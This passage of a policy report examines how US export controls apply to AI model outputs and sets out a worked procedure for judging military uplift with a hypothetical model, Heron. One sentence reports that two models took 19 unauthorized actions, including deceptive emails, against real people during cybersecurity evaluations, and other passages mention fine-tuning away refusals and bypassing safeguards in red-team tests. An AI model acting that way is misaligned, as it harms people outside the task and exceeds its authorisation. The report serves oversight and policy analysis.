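The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending of the item. The ITAR do not explicitly define the term. The militia's engineer can't be the exporter because she is the recipient.

Just Security concludes that the exporter is the company that developed the model, at least if the same company kept the weights private and gave the user access. The company decides who can open an account and what the filters block. Civil liability is strict, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering.

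This is probably the best reading of the current rules, but it stretches the idea of control. The developer doesn't choose the model's answer the way an employee chooses a drawing to email abroad, and usually doesn't see the answer before the user does.

The exporter is even harder to identify when two companies share the work. If a software firm rents access to the model and builds an engineering assistant on it, the firm chooses the customers while the developer sets most of the safeguards. SIPRI notes that some companies and researchers may not realize they are exporters, and the software firm could easily be one of them.

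If the engineer downloads a published model and runs it on her own computer, no US company sends her the answer. The same text could therefore be an export if a hosted service sends it, but involve no new export if a downloaded model produces it.

### Three bad options for developers

On this reading of the law, the institute argues, developers have three options, and none of them works.

A developer could classify each answer before the user sees it, but an expert may need hours for each one, and the developer also has to know who is asking and where they are. The same information might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about both nationality and location. In June 2026 Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign users from Americans, even though it didn't have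 to classify any answers.

An automatic filter would be faster, but controlled answers are probably rare, so even an accurate filter would block mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service gives 100 million answers a day and 100 of them contain controlled information. A filter that caught 99 percent of those and wrongly blocked 0.1 percent of the rest would stop 99 controlled answers and about 100,000 harmless ones. If an expert spent two hours reviewing each blocked answer, the developer would need about 25,000 experts working eight-hour days.

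The second option is to block whole subjects, but the two control lists cover so much of aerospace, electronics and advanced manufacturing that the model would lose much of its value to students and ordinary engineers. The third option is to release the model without such controls and accept the risk of penalties.

This dilemma arises only if the law requires near-perfect compliance. The institute proposes strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest. A filter covering a few narrowly defined subjects would be much more likely to work than one covering both lists.

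The institute also wants officials to consider what foreign models can already provide. The Commerce Department can relax controls on an item that foreign suppliers also offer, but it does so one item at a time, and a foreign model may produce information about thousands of items.

National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that US government evaluators judged China's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. This doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is equally good at designing missile seekers. Officials would have to compare the models on that task before concluding that a US control was pointless.

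Controls on a model's answers could also face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment may give a model's outputs some protection.

### Controlled information and uplift

The institute tested for controlled information, which is different from uplift. Suppose the model gives the militia an accurate specification for a rocket motor casing. The ITAR may control the specification, but the militia gains nothing if it can't buy the alloy or machine the part. A wrong specification could reduce its chance of success.

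An answer that export controls don't cover may still determine whether a project succeeds. The engineer might paste in her autopilot code and ask why the drone drifts when it loses the satellite signal. The model finds a sign error in a standard navigation formula taught at university. The correction probably falls under the exclusion for general scientific and engineering principles, but it could be what the militia needed to make the drone work.

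Uplift can also build up over many exchanges. The engineer might ask 500 questions about motors, batteries and code over several months. Each answer may be free of technical data, even though together they raise the militia's chance of success from 20 to 30 percent. An official who classified the answers one at a time would find nothing to control.

The article argues that the greatest threat may be an "on-demand technical consultant" that improves designs, solves problems and adapts its explanations to the user. Much of a consultant's value comes from ordinary advice given at the right moment, and the definition of technical data covers such advice poorly.

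The ITAR's control on defense services may fit better, because it covers assistance as well as information. It is unclear whether a company provides such assistance when its model answers a stranger.

Finding controlled information in a model's answers can still serve as a warning. If a model explains restricted details of missile guidance in response to plain questions, its developer has good reason to test whether it also gives uplift. Finding none is less reassuring, because the search could miss all 500 of the engineer's questions.

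### Abilities the developer didn't plan

The maker of the thermal monocular decides its frame rate before building it, and the design documents record the choice. An AI developer chooses the training data, the amount of computation and the general goals, but has to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

The developer's records from the time of development are one of the main sources of evidence in export classification, but they are less useful for an AI model because it can have military uses that nobody intended. If nobody planned for the model to correct drone guidance, the records will contain nothing about it. They could be complete and honest and still not help in judging uplift.

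Testing can miss a capability that a model has. If testers give the model a hard guidance problem 40 times and it fails every time, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a user who made 50 attempts would have a 97 percent chance of getting at least one correct solution. The user would still have to identify it, but could do so by trying each solution in a flight simulator.

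The developer may also learn of an ability only after release. An owner of the monocular might find a new use for it, but its range and frame rate would stay the same. A model's customers can discover that it does something its developer never measured, so the classification may have been wrong from the start.

### Changes after a ruling

How quickly a ruling on a model goes out of date depends partly on whether it covers the weights or the service.

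The developer can change the filters without changing the weights. Fable 5 returned with a new filter, but the underlying model may have been the same. A ruling on the service would have needed review, even though the change was meant to make the service safer, whereas a ruling on unchanged weights would still have applied.

Customers can also change what the model can do by connecting it to other software. If the militia's engineer links the hosted model to a flight simulator, the model can test its own designs and correct them. That might raise her chance of success from 22 to 27 percent, even though the weights and filters stay the same. The developer may not know she has done this.

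Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the weights. A customer might train a model on records of drone flights to improve its advice on drone guidance. Someone who holds the weights can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so a ruling that relied on those refusals would no longer be accurate.

Publishing a model's weights makes all of this harder to manage, because nobody can meaningfully control them afterward (*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong).

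The January 2025 rule's exemption for published weights makes sense once people have downloaded a model, because a license requirement would then do little.

Before publication, the developer can still decide to keep a model's weights private. An uplift judgment at that point would have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model. It would also have to allow for tools that don't exist yet, because published weights will still be available when someone builds them.

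### When testing may itself be an export

The developer needs skilled testers, and many of the best are foreign. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025) that working with foreign testers may break export law even if all the testing takes place inside the United States. Khawam and Schnabel work at the Law Reform Institute, so the article isn't independent support for the institute's view of outputs.

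One example is testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Evaluators ask the model to design pathogen sequences and write matching laboratory instructions, question it at length about weapons, and record how easily they can get past its safeguards. The prompts, the answers and the final report could all contain controlled information. If an American tester in Washington sends her results to a British colleague in California, she may have made a deemed export to the United Kingdom.

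Government authorization can take a month or more, while developers under competitive pressure try to finish their tests in weeks. A developer may delay the release, use only US testers, take the legal risk or test less.

Exemptions depend on the regime. Under the EAR, exporters need no license to send certain biological technologies to members of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants work together against chemical and biological proliferation. The ITAR require authorization for exports to almost any foreign person, and their exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia don't cover biological agents.

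Both departments can issue authorizations that last several years and cover named foreign parties, so a developer with a regular team needn't apply before every test. Adding a foreign specialist at short notice would be harder, and a developer might want to do that if a new model showed an unexpected ability.

US testers face a separate uncertainty under the EAR, which prohibit Americans anywhere from providing services that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. A researcher whose test gets a model to describe a step toward a weapon might reasonably want written assurance that the prohibition doesn't apply. Bloomfield and colleagues think it shouldn't apply to good-faith safety tests, but they want BIS to say so explicitly.

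In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". It asked for general authorization to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licenses. The request is evidence that at least one major developer sees a practical problem, though OpenAI also benefits from lighter rules. Bloomfield and colleagues explain the legal risk in detail but don't identify a test that a developer canceled or weakened because of it.

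Tests of conventional military uplift could often raise ITAR issues, because many of the questions would concern defense articles. Some tests might qualify for the exemptions for the three allied countries. But the developer can't classify an answer until the model has produced it. If a French engineer is running the test, any export to her has already happened by the time an expert can read the answer.

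The same can happen when foreign employees use an unreleased model in their ordinary work, especially if the model doesn't yet have its final safeguards. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defense companies already use. An AI developer's plan would include screening staff, limiting their access to the model and logging how they use it.

Export law also gives developers a reason to test their models before release, because they may be liable if a public model sends controlled information to foreign users.

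Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep that incentive while making the tests easier to run lawfully. They propose an EAR license exception and a matching ITAR exemption for approved organizations that screen their staff, keep records for the government and undergo regular audits. Foreign testers might have to come from low-risk countries. That limit would make leaks less likely, but it could exclude a specialist who left a hostile country's weapons program and knows where that program is stuck.

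## A shared procedure for judging military uplift, worked through

In the procedure below, the developer measures what its model can do and the state supplies the baseline, because each knows its own part best. The procedure was constructed for this report by combining parts of export law with current practice in AI testing.

1. A developer whose model passes a published threshold, such as an amount of training compute, notifies the government before release.
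2. The developer tests the model on published military tasks and sends in the results with a provisional class: above the line, below it or in doubt.
3. Officials compare the results with what particular foreign actors can already do. They may keep that baseline secret.
4. Within 30 days the government issues a ruling that confirms or changes the class and carries an expiry date.
5. The developer can appeal to a panel outside the department that ruled.
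6. The developer files again if it makes any of the changes the ruling lists.

The line is the amount of uplift at which a developer's obligations begin. Suppose the government sets it at 15 percentage points. Before giving the public access to a model above the line, a developer must show that its safeguards work. It also needs a license to send the model's weights abroad.

Steps 2 to 5 follow export law fairly closely. Step 1 is stricter, because a firm that classifies its product as EAR99 normally doesn't have to tell anyone before it starts selling. Congress would probably have to create a duty to notify. Mark and Scher, in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), conclude that agencies would need new legislation before they could make developers get approval for a release. They also warn that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI, which is one reason for the 30-day limit in step 4.

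### One model through the procedure

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, Heron, with 3 × 10^26 operations. This exceeds the notice threshold of 10^26, so the developer notifies the government. One of the published tasks is to build the jam-resistant drone, and the rules define the standard actor as three engineers with no weapons experience and eight weeks to work. Testing the whole task would require hundreds of teams, so the developer tests four steps separately.

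| Step | Success without Heron | Success with Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sensors | 90% | 90% |
| Writing navigation code | 40% | 60% |
| Fitting the parts together | 70% | 70% |
| Flight testing and correction | 80% | 80% |

To estimate the chance of completing the drone, the developer multiplies the four figures:

without Heron: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.20

with Heron: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30

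This assumes that the steps are independent, which is rarely quite true. The uplift comes to 10 percentage points, and the developer classifies Heron as below the threshold.

Officials know something the developer doesn't. A foreign weapons program has excellent hardware engineers, who would succeed 95 percent of the time at each of the other three steps, but its programmers would produce working navigation code only 20 percent of the time. For that program, the calculation is:

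without Heron: 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.17

with Heron: 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51

The uplift is 34 percentage points, more than twice the threshold. The developer tested its model honestly and competently but reached the wrong class because it didn't know that navigation code was the only thing holding this program back.

### Why the developer can't simply report one number

Uplift compares the same actor with and without the model, so the developer's figure for success with the model must also depend on the actor. It would be easier for the developer to report a single figure and for officials to subtract their baseline from it, but for Heron that gives the wrong answer. The result is 30 − 17 = 13 percentage points, which is below the line, but it comes from subtracting an established weapons program's baseline from the success rate of three novices using the model.

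Results for each step avoid the worst of this problem, because officials can substitute the real program's figures wherever it differs from the standard team. But officials still have to assume that Heron would bring the program's programmers up to the same 60 percent as the novices. The programmers might get more out of the model than the novices did, or they might not trust it. To find out, officials would need the model itself and testers who resemble the program's staff.

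They could already arrange this with some companies. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part.

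So the state has to be able to repeat some of the developer's measurements as well as supply the baseline.

### Keeping the baseline secret

A ruling can reveal part of a secret baseline. Heron's developer calculated an uplift of 10 percentage points, and the government has replied that the true figure is over 15. From this, the developer can infer that some real program would gain more than the standard team. If the ruling requires filters only on navigation code, the developer and any foreign agent on its staff can also guess which step the program is stuck on.

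The government could hide the step by requiring the same package of filters for the whole task. Those filters would block more harmless questions, such as students' questions about sensors. The government would also have to limit repeat filings, because a developer that submitted ten slightly different versions of Heron could narrow down the baseline by noting which ones crossed the line.

Secrecy also creates the opposite danger, because officials who want to restrict a particular company could raise their estimate of the uplift after seeing its results, and the company would have no way to tell. As a safeguard, officials could write down the baseline, date it and deposit it with an inspector general before they open the developer's file. A later investigator could then see whether anyone had changed the baseline to get a particular answer, although the baseline itself could still be wrong.

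In some cases the state can turn secret knowledge into something a developer may use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, had given it a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones, and that it had used the list to build a filter. The baseline for one weapons program would be much harder to rewrite in a form that is safe to share, because it describes what that program lacks, while a list like the NNSA's describes what nuclear weapons work involves in general.

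### The appeal and the foreign model

Heron's developer appeals. It can't see the baseline, though it could hire a lawyer with a security clearance to examine it. It can also argue from public facts. A foreign company has published the weights of a model that gets navigation code right 55 percent of the time in tests by Heron's developer, which is good evidence for the appeal.

The panel asks government testers to check the figure, and they confirm it. The weapons program can download the foreign model today, and using it would raise the program's chance of success to 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.47. Heron would raise it to 0.51, so Heron's uplift is only about 4 percentage points. The panel moves Heron below the line.

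Foreign developers don't file anything under this procedure, but their models can determine the result. If a developer publishes its model's weights, the state's testers can download and test the model without the developer's cooperation. Models that a foreign military keeps to itself are harder to assess, and officials would have to estimate their capabilities from intelligence.

The panel's answer is right for Heron, but giving the same answer for one model after another could be dangerous. Suppose American and foreign developers release eight models in succession, and each raises the program's success at navigation code by 5 percentage points, so that it climbs from 20 percent to 60 percent overall. Each model adds about 4 points to the program's chance of completing the drone, and none crosses the line, but together they add 34 points.

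Officials could deal with this by calculating uplift twice, once against today's baseline and once against the baseline on a fixed date. They could use the first figure to judge whether restricting Heron would achieve anything. The second would show how much easier the drone has become to build, which may call for a different response, such as tighter controls on sensors or better jammers.

The procedure also has to address what the developer may do during the appeal. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to state clearly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Under this procedure, the provisional class could stand until the government decides, so the developer would benefit if the government missed its deadline. This would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but an understaffed agency would then clear models by default.

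Four months later the developer connects Heron to a flight simulator, which is one of the changes listed in the ruling. The developer files again, with new results only for flight testing, since the other three steps haven't changed.

### Why the notice rule matters more than the reviewer's accuracy

Officials looked at Heron only because the developer had to notify them. The developer believed its model was below the threshold, so under a voluntary procedure it would have had no reason to ask them.

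Suppose developers release 10 models in a year that are truly above the line. They declare 6 of them, ask the government about 2, and silently clear the other 2. The 6 declared models need no further detection. If reviewers are right 90 percent of the time, they recognize 1.8 of the 2 models that developers ask about, on average, for a total of 7.8. The alternatives compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Models found |
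|---|---|---|
| Review that is right 90% of the time | 6 + 0.9 × 2 | 7.8 |
| Perfect review | 6 + 2 | 8 |
| 90% review, plus an audit of a fifth of the cleared models | 7.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 2 | 8.16 |
| 90% review, plus compulsory notice that reaches 90% of the cleared models | 7.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 | 9.42 |

Perfect reviewers would find only 0.2 more dangerous models than fallible ones, because they would never see the 2 that developers cleared. Compulsory notice would let the fallible reviewers find 1.62 more. With compulsory notice, reviewers who recognized only 53 percent of the dangerous models they saw would do as well as perfect reviewers without it. Commerce's referrals used to have the same problem, because State and Defense couldn't correct classifications that nobody sent them.

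The result depends on how developers behave. If they had asked about all 4 models they didn't declare, notice would have added nothing, and only better reviewers could have improved the result. But silent mistakes like Heron's are likely to be common.

The example also leaves out the harmless models. Suppose developers clear another 40 models that really are below the line. Compulsory notice would bring 36 of those to reviewers, who would wrongly place 3.6 of them above the line. The government would carry out about 38 extra reviews to find 1.62 dangerous models, or 23 reviews for each one. The audit would need as many reviews per dangerous model, because it picks models at random, but it would wrongly restrict only 0.8 harmless models. Auditors who followed up suspicious results would probably do better.

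Those reviews would take staff time and delay the release of useful models. They would also give the government copies of valuable models, or access to them, which thieves might target. The example also leaves out how developers would react. Some might train a model just below the notice threshold or move the work abroad, while the prospect of an audit might lead others to ask when they otherwise wouldn't. It is also optimistic to assume that reviewers would do as well on the models developers cleared as on the ones they asked about, since the uplift of the cleared models may be harder to see.

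### What already exists

The nearest official counterpart is the voluntary mechanism in the executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", much as a manufacturer asks for a jurisdiction ruling. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials, based on a classified test of cyber capabilities. The developer can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order provides no appeal and creates no right that a developer could enforce in court.

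Because the test is classified, a developer can't compare its model with the threshold. The developer has to guess whether asking officials is worthwhile, unless they choose to share their assessments.

The White House completed a more detailed framework in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking capabilities. The framework reportedly applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. But a person familiar with the briefing said that officials hadn't clearly defined either term, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Officials could read "national security risk" broadly enough to include conventional weapons. Outsiders can't check whether they do, because the framework was still unpublished on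 September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The NSA's deputy director also didn't name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Its agreements are meant to inform the government and lead to voluntary improvements. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models with safeguards turned off. During its cybersecurity evaluations in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including sending deceptive emails. A government that tested models on military tasks would need to isolate them much more tightly.

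In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. But AI companies can limit such evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a White House accord on September 29. Each company is to have its own controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. It isn't legally enforceable, and the heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super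 intelligence’ accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month.

Illinois's audit law and California's laws on AI auditors also use outside checks to back up a developer's own judgment. State auditors have no foreign intelligence service to consult, so for conventional weapons they would have to work from a public baseline.

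The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would make a review of this kind compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial modifications, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

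| Arrangement | Who judges first | Who reviews | Does it cover conventional military uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | The developer, in deciding whether to ask | The NSA director, with other officials | No, only cyber capabilities |
| CAISI agreements | The developer | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | Possibly, as part of "national security" |
| UK AISI tests | The developer | UK AISI | Not in the July tests, which concerned cybersecurity |
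| Nuclear work with NNSA | Anthropic and NNSA together | NNSA | No, only nuclear risks |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Evaluators the developer admits | Only if the developer lets them test it |
| White House accord | The developer | An auditor the developer hires, then its board | Not named; it names cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Illinois and California audit laws | The developer | An outside auditor | No secret baseline available |
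| American AI Security Act (bill) | The developer, in its own safety tests | The NSA | No, only cyber, chemical, biological and radiological risks |

Heron could pass through nearly all of these without anyone asking about drones. There is a reasonable argument for starting with weapons that can kill thousands at once, and with cyberattacks, which models can already carry out. But if an arrangement covers only those risks, help with conventional weapons is examined only when the developer chooses to look for it.

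### Whether developers should decide

A developer can test a model every week while still training it, and can fix a problem before anyone outside knows the model exists. Government reviewers usually arrive much later. Companies were reportedly told to submit models to the August framework close to launch, when changes are expensive. A developer that does its own testing also doesn't have to hand its most valuable property to anyone else.

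Heron is the best reply to this argument. More testing wouldn't have helped, because the developer lacked information about someone else's weapons program. A developer also has a commercial reason to prefer a low estimate of uplift.

### Whether the state should decide

Only the state can combine a model's test results with intelligence about foreign programs. Josh Gottheimer, one of the two House members behind the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, and he is clearly right about the clearances.

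The government's own capacity is doubtful too. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Spending that entire budget on the 38 extra reviews in the screening example would allow about $260,000 for each. Two former officials said the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will politicize its findings, although others think it could bring the center more prominence and money.

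The state is also a military customer, so it has a stake in the ruling. Officials who want to buy a model may prefer a ruling that keeps its developer in business, or one that keeps the model away from everybody else. They could also use an unfavorable ruling to pressure a supplier that refuses their terms.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that this last worry is real. Around the time it blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, the government also proposed contract terms that would give it free rein over the AI tools it buys, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. This is good evidence that officials will use a national security power against a supplier during an argument about military use, but not that anyone has distorted a technical finding. The June letter on Fable 5 also came from Commerce, not the Pentagon.

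Still, the NSA is part of the Pentagon, and its director decides which models the executive order covers. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put AI oversight under civilian leadership, argues that this oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would still depend on the Pentagon and the intelligence services for much of the baseline. But it could separate the officials who buy models from those who judge them, and the sealed baseline would make interference easier to detect.

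The companies may also influence the state through regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates. Only a handful of companies reportedly attended when officials presented the August framework, and smaller developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the largest firms. Their worry is plausible, though nobody has shown that the large companies shaped the rules to that end. In the procedure for Heron, capture might produce a test that only the largest developers could afford, or a line set just above their current models. The government could make both easier to spot by publishing the tasks, the test methods and the names of the companies it consulted, since only the baseline needs to stay secret.

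### Whether independent auditors should decide

An auditor that neither sells models nor buys weapons has less reason to want a particular answer. It can also compare how several developers run the same test, which no single developer can do.

But an auditor that a developer hires may be lenient to keep the contract. The industry might also write the auditors' standards. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's AI task force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. A public body could make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit by assigning the auditors and paying them from a fee that all developers share.

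Auditors would also need security clearances to see the baseline, and the government could withdraw the clearances if it disliked their conclusions. So auditors are better suited to checking the developer's measurements than to making the final judgment. An auditor without a clearance could have confirmed that Heron raised success at navigation code from 40 to 60 percent, but couldn't have known that a weapons program was stuck on that step.
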